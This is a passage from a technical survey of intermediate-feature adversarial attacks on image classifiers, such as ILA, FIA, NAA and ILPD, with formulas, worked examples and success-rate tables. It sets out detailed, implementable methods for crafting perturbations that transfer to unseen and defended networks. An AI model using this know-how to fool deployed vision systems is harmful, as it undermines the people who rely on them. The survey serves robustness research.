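All the attacks described so far increase a loss computed from the surrogate's final output. Attacks on intermediate features instead use a loss computed from the values in one of the surrogate's middle layers. The attacker still changes only pixels, within the same perturbation limit.

Let $F_l(x)$ be the values that layer $l$ of the surrogate computes from image $x$, written as one long vector. The simplest attack of this kind looks for the permitted image whose features are farthest from the original ones:

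$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ \lVert F_l(x^{adv})-F_l(x)\rVert_2$$

The attacker backpropagates the gradient of this distance from layer $l$ to the pixels, then updates the image as in I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. This update doesn't use the correct label or the layers after $l$. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the distance to the features of a second image that has the desired label. In the untargeted version, the distance at the original image is zero, its lowest possible value, so it gives no direction for the first step, and the attacker has to use something else, such as random noise or the classification loss.

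Attacks target middle layers because different networks are thought to have more in common there than at their outputs. Early layers of an image classifier respond to simple patterns and later layers to more complex ones. In *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) hypothesised that features are similar across networks up to a certain layer, after which each network represents complex patterns differently. If so, an attack should transfer best when it targets the last layer whose features other networks still share.

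Much the same group gave a second, geometric reason a year later. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) pointed out that larger perturbations usually transfer better but are also easier to see. Two perturbations that are equally faint in the image can change the features by very different amounts, so an attacker can look for a larger effect on the features without making the perturbation easier to see.

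### Copying another image's features

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) attacked features before anyone did so to improve transfer. They tested whether a slightly altered image could have similar internal features to a very different image, as well as the same label. They paired each source image with an unrelated guide image, then used a general-purpose optimiser to bring the source's features as close as possible to the guide's while changing no pixel value by more than 10.

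They tried this on 100 random pairs with Caffenet, an early ImageNet network, using the last layer before the class scores. The network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label, although the optimiser used no labels. A photograph of a car could still look like a car while its features almost matched those of a dog photograph. When they repeated the test with several networks, the networks that had not been used to alter an image misclassified it 54% of the time on average, but usually did not give it the guide's label.

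Two of their other experiments matter for later attacks. In the first, they replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image. The optimiser could then reduce the distance to the guide's features by at most 20%, compared with half or more in most layers of the real network. The linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues gave as the cause of adversarial examples therefore doesn't explain these.

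In the other experiment, Sabour and colleagues gave Caffenet random weights. At a limit of 10, the optimiser reduced the distance to the guide to 12% of its original value in both the trained network and one version of the random network. Large feature changes are evidently possible in a network that has learned nothing, so an attacker who causes one has not necessarily disturbed anything that other networks have also learned.

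### Transferable Adversarial Perturbations

Zhou, Hou and colleagues made transfer the aim in 2018, with the attack they described in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (TAP). It maximises the sum of three terms:

$$J(x^{adv},y)+\lambda\sum_{l}\big\lVert T(F_l(x^{adv}))-T(F_l(x))\big\rVert_2+\eta\sum_i\big|R_i(x^{adv}-x)\big|$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second adds up feature distances over many layers, or all layers for some surrogates. The function $T$ takes the square root of each value's size and keeps its sign, so that a few very large values don't dominate the distance. In the third term, $R_i$ is the average perturbation in a 3×3-pixel window. If the values of neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, the average is near zero, so this term rewards smooth perturbations. Dong and colleagues achieved something similar a year later by blurring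 the gradient.

Zhou and colleagues ran five iterations at a limit of 16 on 1,000 images. They reported the target's accuracy. The table shows the corresponding error rates, in percent, for Inception v4, which misclassified 2.4% of the unaltered images.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 32.3 | 52.7 | 77.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 48.5 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| ResNet v2 | 38.0 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
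| VGG16 | 75.5 | not tested | 71.9 |

TAP's large advantage with Inception v3 disappears with the other surrogates, and with VGG16 it does worse than plain I-FGSM. Zhou and colleagues had introduced the feature term because the gradient of the classification loss becomes extremely small as it passes back through many layers. VGG16 has few layers and much larger gradients, so they thought the feature term would help less there. However, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not by itself weaken it. The balance between the terms may matter more, since the large gradient of the classification loss in VGG16 could outweigh the feature term.

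TAP's advantage with Inception v3 may come partly from a step after the last iteration, which takes the sign of each pixel's total change and multiplies it by the full limit of 16. This makes the overall perturbation about as large as the limit allows. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM have no such step, and Chen and colleagues later found that the overall size of the perturbation accounts for much of the difference between attacks.

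Zhou and colleagues also tested the added terms separately, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The feature term greatly increased errors on ordinary networks but only slightly on adversarially trained ones. The smoothness term increased errors on every adversarially trained network but slightly weakened the attack on Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2. Giving the feature term more weight in the full attack improved transfer to ordinary networks but reduced transfer to adversarially trained ones. These results fit the idea of shared features if adversarial training teaches a network different features from the surrogate's.

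### The Activation Attack

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, returned to Sabour's idea of imitating another image, this time to make other networks assign a chosen label. Their Activation Attack minimises

$$\lVert F_l(x_{target})-F_l(x^{adv})\rVert_2$$

over ten iterations, with the momentum update of MI-FGSM. For each source image they drew a target label at random. From a small collection of images with that label, they took the one whose features were farthest from the source's.

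They listed three assumptions behind the attack. Small pixel changes must be able to move the features far enough to change the label. The surrogate and the target must have learned similar features. The classes must also lie in similar directions from one another in both feature spaces, because otherwise a change that moves the features towards "aeroplane" in one network would not do so in the other.

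All three assumptions seemed to hold on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of about 18. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the Activation Attack made ResNet-50 predict the chosen label 75.1% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the targeted version of MI-FGSM. With VGG19 as the surrogate, the rates were 55.6% and 37.7%.

On ImageNet, the attack from DenseNet-121 made ResNet-50 misclassify 80.6% of the images, compared with 47.8% for MI-FGSM, but ResNet-50 gave the chosen label to only 2.6%, hardly more than the 2.3% for MI-FGSM. The third assumption had apparently failed, as Inkawhich and colleagues found that no layer of the ImageNet DenseNet separated the classes well, so moving towards one image of a class might not lead into a large region belonging to that class. They suggested aiming at the average of several images instead. Later attacks on vision-language models again matched another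 input's features, using the models' embeddings.

### The Intermediate Level Attack

An attacker who maximises a distance needs no second image but has no say over the direction in which the features move. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which Huang and colleagues developed in their two papers, takes the direction from an adversarial example that an ordinary attack has already produced. The 2019 version works as follows:

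1. Run an ordinary attack on the surrogate, for example ten iterations of I-FGSM, to get an adversarial example $x'$.
2. Record how $x'$ changes the features at layer $l$. This is the reference change, $\Delta' = F_l(x')-F_l(x)$.
3. Return to the original image and start a second attack. At each step, compute the current feature change $\Delta'' = F_l(x'')-F_l(x)$ and adjust the pixels to push it further in the direction of $\Delta'$.
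4. After ten iterations, keep $x''$ as the adversarial example.

The 2018 version started the second attack from $x'$ instead of the original image. The reasoning in both versions is that $x'$ overfits to the surrogate but still transfers far better than random noise, so its direction must be partly right. It's therefore worth making the direction somewhat less accurate to get a larger change, but not too much, because a perturbation in a poor direction achieves little, as with random noise.

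The projection loss makes this trade in the simplest way. It maximises the length of $\Delta''$ measured along the reference direction:

$$\frac{\Delta''\cdot\Delta'}{\lVert\Delta'\rVert_2}$$

The denominator is constant, so the attack maximises only the dot product. Unlike the plain distance, the dot product has a useful gradient at the original image, so the second attack can start there.

Suppose a layer has only two values and the reference change is (3, 4), which has length 5. The second attack could produce a change of either (6, 0), which has length 6, or (4, 4), which has length about 5.7. An attack that maximizes plain distance would produce (6, 0). But the projection onto the reference is (6 × 3 + 0 × 4)/5 = 3.6 for (6, 0) and (4 × 3 + 4 × 4)/5 = 5.6 for (4, 4). ILA would therefore produce (4, 4), which is slightly shorter but points in almost the same direction as the reference.

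The flexible loss separates length from direction and lets the attacker set the balance with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\alpha\,\frac{\lVert\Delta''\rVert_2}{\lVert\Delta'\rVert_2}+\frac{\Delta''\cdot\Delta'}{\lVert\Delta''\rVert_2\,\lVert\Delta'\rVert_2}$$

The second term is the cosine similarity between the two changes. In the example, it is 0.60 for (6, 0) and 0.99 for (4, 4), and the length ratios are 1.20 and 1.13. With $\alpha=3$, the totals are 4.20 and 4.38, so (4, 4) again has the higher total. If $\alpha$ is above about 5.7, (6, 0) has the higher total. In tests with ResNet18 as the surrogate, the best flexible loss beat the projection loss by only about one percentage point, and the best $\alpha$ was different for each target. Huang and colleagues therefore used the projection loss for most of their experiments.

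They compared 20 iterations of an ordinary attack with ten iterations of the same attack followed by ten of ILA. These are the error rates on the CIFAR-10 test set, in percent, with ResNet18 as the surrogate and a limit of about 4:

| Network | I-FGSM | I-FGSM, then ILA | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, then ILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 55.6 | 72.5 | 66.2 | 69.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 54.2 | 72.3 | 64.9 | 69.6 |
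| GoogLeNet | 41.4 | 64.2 | 54.9 | 62.3 |
| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 96.7 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 88.7 |

ILA transfers better than the attack it started from but fools the surrogate slightly less often, as one would expect if it reduces overfitting. I-FGSM is also a better reference for ILA than MI-FGSM, even though MI-FGSM transfers better on its own.

On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues used Inception v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of about 15. Applying ILA to DI-FGSM raised the error rate on Inception v4 from 49.8% to 73.3%, so intermediate features and input transformations worked well together. Applying ILA to their own reimplementation of TAP raised the rate from 78.5% to 83.7%.

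### Choosing the layer without the target

ILA's results depend on the layer, and an attacker who cannot query the target needs some way to choose it. Huang and colleagues found a rule that uses only the surrogate. They ran ILA against each layer in turn and then computed, at every layer of the surrogate, the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta''\rVert_2}{\lVert\Delta'\rVert_2}$$

This is the ratio of the size of the new feature change to that of the reference change at that layer. The ratio usually peaks at the layer under attack, but there is no peak when the attack targets one of the last few layers. The rule is to attack the latest layer that still produces a peak, which in ResNet18 is the end of the third of its four main blocks.

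With I-FGSM as the first attack, the rule picked the best layer for three of the four CIFAR-10 surrogates. For GoogLeNet it picked a much later layer than the best one, but the results were at most 1.3 percentage points worse on any target. The rule did less well with C&W as the first attack, where picking the wrong layer in GoogLeNet made the results up to 7.3 points worse.

### Using every step of the first attack

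ILA uses only the end point of the first attack. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, also used the images along the way. Let $h_t$ be the features after $t$ steps, $h_0$ the features of the original image, and $l_t$ the surrogate's loss after $t$ steps. Li and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the loss from the feature change:

$$\min_w\ \sum_{t=0}^{p}\big(w\cdot(h_t-h_0)-l_t\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

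The second attack then pushes the features along $w$ instead of along ILA's reference change. The penalty $\lambda$ is needed because a layer may have many thousands of values, while ten iterations provide only a few data points.

As $\lambda$ grows, the direction of $w$ approaches that of a simple weighted sum:

$$\sum_t l_t\,(h_t-h_0)$$

ILA's reference direction is the special case in which the sum contains only the final step. Li and colleagues used the infinite-$\lambda$ limit in their main experiments because it takes less computation and performs nearly as well. On CIFAR-100 it averaged 79.38%, compared with 79.55% for the best finite $\lambda$. Their main results therefore come from averaging the feature changes of all steps, with more weight on steps with a high loss, and the regression adds little.

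They also scaled each feature change to length 1 first, so that the small early changes would count. Suppose an early step changes the features by (1, 0) at a loss of 1, and the final step changes them by (3, 4) at a loss of 3. The scaled changes are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their sum, weighted by loss, is (2.8, 2.4). The early step has turned the direction noticeably towards the first value, compared with the final change alone.

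The next table shows average success rates, in percent, on ten ImageNet networks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of about 8:

| First attack | Alone | With ILA | With all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.3 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| PGD | 29.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.9 | 54.4 | 57.5 |
| TAP | 42.9 | 62.9 | 64.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from ILA, and using all the steps adds one to four points. At a limit of about 26, ILA and the refinement both reached 95% when starting from I-FGSM. MI-FGSM was a poorer guide than I-FGSM, as it was in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

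A larger overall perturbation explains much of momentum's gain over I-FGSM, so it could also explain the gain here. When Li and colleagues limited the root-mean-square change instead of the largest change to any pixel, I-FGSM averaged 54.8% on ImageNet, ILA 74.7% and their refinement 76.7%. The gain over I-FGSM was smaller than in the table but still about 20 points, so most of it must come from the perturbation's direction.

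On CIFAR-100, ILA transferred best when guided by the result of about ten I-FGSM iterations. Longer I-FGSM runs transferred better by themselves, but using them as guides made ILA's transfer steadily worse. Li and colleagues concluded that the results of early iterations overfit less to the surrogate.

### Which layers work

If networks share features up to a certain depth and then diverge, the best layer to attack should depend on the surrogate, not the target. Inkawhich and colleagues found this in 2019 when they plotted the Activation Attack's success against layer depth. The curve had the same shape for every target they tried. An attacker can therefore find the best layer by testing on a second network of their own.

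In these papers, an "intermediate" layer can be almost any layer before the output, and the best one was not always in the middle. The supplement by Inkawhich and colleagues shows that the best layer for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 was the last one before the class scores. On ImageNet, a much earlier layer of the same design worked best. ILA's best results from Inception v3 also came from an early layer, before the network's first Inception block.

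In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained small networks at each of several layers of an ImageNet surrogate to estimate the probability that the layer's features belong to a given class. Their targeted attack raises this probability for the chosen class, so it does not rely on a single target image. The attack worked best at the end of the third of four blocks in DenseNet-121 and near the end of the third of four in ResNet-50.

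They then compared the small networks' predictions with the surrogate's own output. The two agreed little in early layers, but agreement rose sharply just after the best layer. This suggested to them that the best layer already contains the general concept of each class, while later layers adapt it to one particular network. Attacks on early layers caused many errors in other networks, but those networks' features resembled the chosen class only in their early layers, and the resemblance faded in later ones. This fits the account of shared features, but the match between the two curves is only a correlation.

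Huang and colleagues explained the weakness of the last layers differently. ILA pushes features in a straight line, which works best if the boundary between labels is flat. The surrogate's boundary is exactly flat at its last layer, but a boundary shared by many networks probably is not, so a straight push there overfits the surrogate. To test this, they added three layers near the end of ResNet18. ILA's results on late layers deteriorated less when the added layers were non-linear than when they were linear. The two explanations are compatible, since in both the last layers are peculiar to the surrogate.

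The choice of layer matters less for ILA than you would expect from these arguments. Li and colleagues tried each of the first 13 layers of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, and even with the worst layer, ILA's adversarial examples transferred better than those from I-FGSM alone.

### Why distance alone is unreliable

A large change to a middle layer doesn't always transfer. In 2020, Inkawhich and colleagues tested feature distance alone in untargeted attacks from DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 on VGG19. With DenseNet-121 it was the best attack by a small margin, but with ResNet-50 it performed differently, especially at a perturbation limit of 8. Their class-probability loss, used without a distance term, often did worse than MI-FGSM. Combining that loss with feature distance was generally best and, at its best layer and a limit of 8, caused 79% error on average, 27 points more than the best ordinary attack.

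Increasing the distance evidently helps. *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022), a follow-up to the refinement by Li and colleagues, varied the attack's settings and found that larger feature changes went with higher success rates. But those attacks already had a direction to follow. The plain distance treats every value in the layer alike, including those that respond to the background or that later layers ignore. In the two-value example, it gives (6, 0) the higher score even if only the second value affects the label. An ordinary attack follows a gradient that passes through the rest of the network, so it favours features that influence the surrogate's decision.

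Summing distances over many layers, as TAP does, can add to the problem because it also rewards changes in layers that are specific to the surrogate or too early to affect the label consistently.

A 2018 experiment by Huang and colleagues suggested that some features are much better targets than others. They attacked each of 256 channels in one layer of ResNet18 separately and tested the results on GoogLeNet. (A channel is the set of values that one filter computes across the image.) Attacks transferred better when they targeted channels whose values varied more from image to image. The researchers thought these channels might hold information that other networks also use, but the channels may just be easier to change by a large amount. Some later attacks developed the idea by weighting each feature by its importance to the surrogate's decision, while others used a method called perturbation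 decay to remove the need for a separate first attack.

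## Weighting features by importance: FIA, NAA and their successors

A plain feature distance treats every value in a layer alike and ignores whether a change raises or lowers it. Some features support the correct label and others count against it, so lowering both kinds partly cancels the attack's effect. From 2021, attack designers replaced the distance with a weighted sum of the features, using weights meant to pick out those that matter to other networks as well as to the surrogate.

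### The Feature Importance-aware Attack

In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argued that a classifier uses any signal that improves its accuracy. These signals include features of the object itself, which other networks probably use too, and faint patterns that only one network has learned. Disturbing those faint patterns does nothing to a different network. Their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) is designed to distinguish the two kinds of signal before it changes the image.

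An obvious measure of a feature's importance is the gradient of the correct label's logit, $z_y$, with respect to that feature:

$$w(x)=\frac{\partial z_y(x)}{\partial F_l(x)}$$

A positive entry means that raising the feature raises the score of the correct label. When the group plotted these gradients for a layer of VGG-16, however, they looked noisy and were often large in parts of the image away from the object. FIA therefore averages them over randomly damaged copies of the image:

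1. Make 30 copies of the original image, setting each pixel to zero with a fixed probability, such as 0.3.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct label's logit with respect to the chosen layer.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and divide the sum by its length. The result is the list of weights, $\bar w$.
4. Run ten iterations of MI-FGSM from the original image to minimise the weighted sum of the features:

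$$\min_{x^{adv}}\ \sum_j \bar w_j\,F_{l,j}(x^{adv})$$

This lowers features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Random masking removes fine detail but leaves the object's shape and general texture. The gradient of a feature that responds to the object should therefore stay similar across the masked copies, while the gradient of a feature specific to the surrogate should fluctuate and largely cancel out.

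Suppose a layer has two features, and three masked copies give gradients of 1.2, −0.9 and 0 for the first and 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5 for the second. The averages, used as weights, are 0.1 and 1.5. (Dividing by the length would rescale both equally.) Lowering the first feature by 3 then counts for 0.3, while lowering the second by 2 counts for 3.0. An attack on the plain distance would rank the first change higher because it is larger. With weights from the first masked copy alone, 1.2 and 1.4, the first change would also count for more, by 3.6 to 2.8.

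DI-FGSM randomly transforms the image during the attack to get a better pixel update. FIA instead masks the image randomly before the attack to choose which features to target. FIA also uses the momentum update, so it combines all three steps in the usual history of these attacks: gradient updates, random image transformations and intermediate features.

Without the masks, FIA's first step would be an ordinary gradient step against the correct label's logit, because by the chain rule, the logit's input gradient is the sum of each feature's input gradient multiplied by that feature's weight. The two attacks would differ only from the second step on. An ordinary attack recomputes the influence of the later layers using the current image, which may already fool the surrogate, while FIA keeps the weights it computed around the original image.

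### How well FIA transferred

Wang and colleagues tested FIA on 1,000 images from the 2017 competition, with a perturbation limit of 16. They attacked the first Inception block of Inception v3 and the third group of convolutions in VGG-16. Their baselines included the plain feature distance and the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), which lowers features above the average activation across channels and raises those below it. The success rates, in percent:

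| Attack | Inception v3 as surrogate: Inception v4 | Inception v3 as surrogate: VGG-16 | Inception v3 as surrogate: ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 | VGG-16 as surrogate: Inception v3 | VGG-16 as surrogate: ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.6 | 38.6 | 7.8 | 80.3 | 45.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 64.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 87.2 | 49.9 |
| Plain feature distance | 60.3 | 38.5 | not reported | 73.6 | not reported |
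| FDA | 42.4 | 31.5 | not reported | 76.1 | not reported |
| FIA | 83.5 | 71.4 | 23.5 | 95.7 | 70.8 |

Weighting the features raised success against Inception v4 by 23 percentage points over the unweighted distance at the same layer. FDA also treats features differently depending on their activation, but it did worse than the unweighted distance when the surrogate was Inception v3, so high activation is evidently a poor sign of importance.

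Against the ensemble-trained network, the choice of surrogate affected the success rate more than the choice of attack. Switching from MI-FGSM to FIA raised the rate by 16 percentage points with Inception v3 as the surrogate and by 26 with VGG-16. Switching the surrogate from Inception v3 to VGG-16 raised it by 37 points for MI-FGSM and by 47 for FIA. Wang and colleagues suggested that a larger network gives the attack a larger space to search, with more poor local optima. With four surrogates together (two ResNets and two VGG networks), FIA fooled the same defended network 75.8% of the time, only five points more than with VGG-16 alone.

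Combining FIA with other methods did not always help. Wang and colleagues combined it with random resizing, gradient blurring and an attack that spreads the perturbation over small patches. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the combination raised the success rate against the ensemble-trained network from 23.5% to 50.9%, but with VGG-16 it lowered the rate from 70.8% to 67.0%.

The group tested the weights by comparing three losses: an unweighted distance, a version weighted by the gradient at the unmasked image, and a version weighted by the gradient averaged over masked copies. The averaged gradient gave the highest success rate by a large margin in every case. Success rose with the number of masked copies and gradually levelled off, so they used 30. Masking half the pixels destroyed too much of the image and sharply reduced success.

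The best masking rate was 0.2 to 0.3 for undefended targets but about 0.1 for defended ones, and the reported results use a different rate for each. A real attacker would have to guess which kind of target they faced. The researchers also chose the layer for each surrogate by testing a few middle layers, and an attacker without access to the target would have to run that test on other networks.

FIA takes little compute because it calculates its weights only once. It needs about 40 gradients for 30 masked copies and ten attack steps, while Admix needs 150 for ten steps. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) compared the two attacks in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch*, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. Averaged over five unseen undefended networks, FIA succeeded 73.7% of the time and Admix 72.1%.

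### Neuron attribution

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) objected in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* that a gradient at one point can badly understate a feature's importance. Suppose a network's output rises by 0.2 for each unit of a feature until the feature reaches 4, then stays at 0.8. If the feature's value is 10, the gradient there is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole output. This is called saturation. The average gradient between 0 and 10 is 0.08, and multiplying it by the feature's value recovers the full 0.8.

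The objection applies to FIA only in part, since FIA takes its gradients at masked copies, where the surrogate may be less certain. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) deals with saturation more directly, by averaging along a path from a baseline image $x'$ to the original image $x$. The baseline is black. Let $F$ be the surrogate's output, $y_j$ a neuron (one value in the chosen layer), and $x_\alpha = x'+\alpha(x-x')$ a point on the path. The neuron's attribution is

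$$A_j=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_\alpha)\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

The first of these derivatives measures how strongly the output responds to the neuron, and the second measures how strongly the neuron responds to a pixel. The attributions of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the outputs for the original and the black image. If the output for the black image is close to zero, this sum is close to the output for the original image.

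Computing this exactly would be far too slow, because it needs a separate gradient for every neuron, or nearly a million at each point on the path. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the two responses have zero covariance along the path, so that the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The formula then shrinks to

$$A_j\approx (y_j-y'_j)\cdot\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_m)$$

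where $y'_j$ is the neuron's value for the black image and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are evenly spaced points on the path. One gradient per point now covers all the neurons, and $n=30$ points are enough.

A two-point path shows the error this can cause. If the output's response to a neuron is 1 and then 3, and the neuron's response to the changing image is 2 and then 4, the true average product is (2 + 12)/2 = 7, but the product of the averages is 2 × 3 = 6. Zhang and colleagues justified the assumption on the grounds that the first response depends on the layers after the neuron and the second on the layers before it. But both responses come from the same sequence of images, so they may still be related. They also thought that separating the two parts might itself improve transfer, because the attack then relies less on how the surrogate's early and late layers fit together.

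NAA minimises the sum of the attributions. The values $y'_j$ and the averaged gradients are constant during the attack, so this sum is a weighted sum of features, as in FIA. In the version that Zhang and colleagues compared with other attacks, the main difference is that FIA computes the weights from 30 masked copies of the image, while NAA uses 30 copies that range from nearly black to full brightness. Lin and colleagues had used the same kind of darkened copies in their scale attack.

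These are the success rates with Inception v3 as the surrogate, in percent:

| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Ensemble-trained Inception v3 | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.1 | 32.7 | 16.0 | 8.1 |
| Plain feature distance | 61.3 | 50.8 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| FIA | 83.2 | 71.6 | 36.1 | 20.0 |
| NAA | 85.0 | 77.1 | 50.5 | 31.5 |

The unweighted distance does worse than MI-FGSM against both defended networks, while the weighted attacks do much better. NAA's advantage over FIA is small on Inception v4 but large on the defended networks. Part of that large advantage may come from a weak FIA baseline, as the FIA paper reported 43.9% and 23.5% for the last two columns. That paper lowered the masking rate for defended targets, so a different rate could explain the discrepancy.

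Zhang and colleagues also added random resizing and the patch-wise method to every attack and tested them against seven more defences. NAA had an average success rate of 57.9%, compared with 52.0% for FIA and 40.1% for the momentum attack. Against a network trained on PGD examples, the five attacks differed much less, with success rates between 41.5% and 46.8%.

### Updated weights and larger masks

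FIA and NAA fix their weights before the attack starts, although the features change with every step. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, therefore recomputed them. Their attack, FMAA, keeps a running total of feature gradients, just as MI-FGSM keeps one of input gradients:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\lambda\,\beta_t+\frac{w(x_t)}{\lVert w(x_t)\rVert_1}$$

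At each step, $w(x_t)$ is an average over 30 masked copies of the current adversarial image, and $\beta_{t+1}$ gives the weights for the next pixel update. A second, standard momentum term stabilizes the update.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, FMAA had an average success rate of 86.2% over nine undefended networks, including the surrogate, compared with 77.1% for FIA. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, FIA already reached 96%, and FMAA improved on it by 1.7 points. Against five defended networks, the gain was largest with Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, from 47.9% for FIA to 66.8% for FMAA.

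The best setting of $\lambda$ complicates the case for updating. He and colleagues found that values between 1.0 and 1.5 worked best and used 1.1. At that setting, the gradient from the original image has a weight of $1.1^9$, or about 2.4, by the tenth step, while the newest gradient has a weight of 1. The attack works best when later gradients add information without outweighing the earliest. *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) goes further and returns to fixed weights, on the grounds that weights computed from the changing image depend more and more on the surrogate. Li, Guo and Chen had similarly found in 2020 that early iterations of I-FGSM gave their attack better directions than late ones.

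The Random Patch Attack (RPA), by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, follows FIA but changes the masks. FIA deletes scattered pixels, which adds noise but removes little information, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. RPA instead divides the image into square patches and multiplies the pixels of randomly chosen patches by random factors between 0 and 1. It alternates between patches one, three, five and seven pixels wide.

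RPA's gains may come partly from using 60 copies where FIA used 30, but its larger patches also seem to contribute, because the set with all four patch sizes beat single-pixel patches. RPA also worked on vision transformers. Its examples built on VGG-16 fooled Swin-B 61.2% of the time, compared with 57.2% for FIA's. *SMP-Attack* (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025) extended this approach with masks that combine several patch sizes and depend on the image's content. In its tests, mixed sizes transferred better than any single size.

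The next table compares three of these attacks with FIA, using results from the paper that introduced each of the three. All adversarial examples come from Inception v3, and the target is Inception v4. FIA used 30 gradients to compute its weights.

| Attack | Gradients used for the weights | Success, % | FIA in the same experiments, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAA | 30 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| RPA | 60 | 85.7 | 83.5 |
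| FMAA | 300 | 90.7 | 80.2 |

FMAA's one large gain over FIA, of ten points, came with ten times as many gradients. He et al. also tested FMAA without momentum in the weights ($\lambda=0$), which needs the same number of gradients, and it did worse. Momentum therefore helps, but the comparison with FIA doesn't show how much of the gain it accounts for. FMAA also attacked an earlier layer of Inception v3 than the one chosen in the FIA paper.

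Importance weights are also used in targeted attacks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) starts from an existing adversarial example and computes averaged gradients for the target label and the original label. Because the regions that matter to a network tend to cluster, it blurs these gradients before combining them into a single set of weights. The refined attack strengthens features that support the target label and weakens those that support the original one.

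### Perturbation decay

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) lets the feature change deviate from its intended direction in order to make it larger. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that this trade-off was not worthwhile. In a test on CIFAR-10, ILA's final feature change had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the intended direction, but smaller changes exactly along that direction raised the target's loss more. The target had the same early layers as the surrogate, which made their features directly comparable but also made the test easier than a normal transfer attack.

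An attacker can't simply enlarge a good feature change, because there may be no image within the perturbation limit that produces it. Intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD) approaches the problem from the other side. It weakens the feature change during the attack and looks for an image that still fools the surrogate's later layers. With $g$ for the layers after layer $l$, it maximises

$$J\Big(g\big(F_l(x)+\tfrac1\gamma\,(F_l(x^{adv})-F_l(x))\big),\,y\Big)$$

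If the adversarial image changes two features by (3, 4) and $\gamma=10$, the later layers receive a change of only (0.3, 0.4), so the attack has to find a direction in which even this small change raises the loss. The change is not weakened when the finished image goes to the target, so the features move ten times as far in the same direction. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives I-FGSM. The attack runs in a single stage and needs no separate guide.

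Li and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation limit of 8 and 100 iterations. Over 13 targets, including four vision transformers, ILPD had an average success rate of 57.1%, compared with 47.0% for an extended version of the 2020 refinement of ILA, 46.9% for DI-FGSM and 46.4% for NAA. NAA did much worse here than in its inventors' tests. Against Swin-B, ILPD succeeded 26.9% of the time and NAA 11.6%. Adding random resizing to ILPD raised its average to 63.2%. Attacks still mostly failed against adversarially trained networks, and a robust ResNet-50 misclassified 11.4% of the ILPD examples, compared with 9.1% for I-FGSM.

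The group also offered an explanation that doesn't involve important features. They measured how well the input gradients of surrogate and target agreed during an I-FGSM attack, using ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. After the first few iterations, the gradients diverged increasingly. One reason is that the surrogate already misclassifies the image while the target still classifies it correctly, so their prediction errors differ. Inserting the target's prediction error into the surrogate's gradient markedly improved transfer. Inserting the target's pattern of active and inactive units also improved it.

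ILPD keeps the input to the later layers close to the original image's features, where the surrogate makes smaller errors and probably agrees better with the target. According to Li and colleagues, ILA and NAA have a similar effect because they approximately replace the later layers' gradient at the current image with the gradient at the original one. FIA's fixed weights also fit this description.

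### More than one step in feature space

A weighted sum with fixed weights is a linear function of the features, so its gradient with respect to them is constant. Every pixel update therefore pushes the features in the same direction. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that existing feature attacks are essentially equivalent to a single step in feature space along the direction of importance.

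P2FA instead changes the features directly. It changes them several times, guided by their importance, then searches for pixels that reproduce the changed features. Liu and colleagues report better transfer than earlier attacks. This search brings back the difficulty that ILPD was designed to avoid, since an image within the perturbation limit may reproduce the desired features only roughly.

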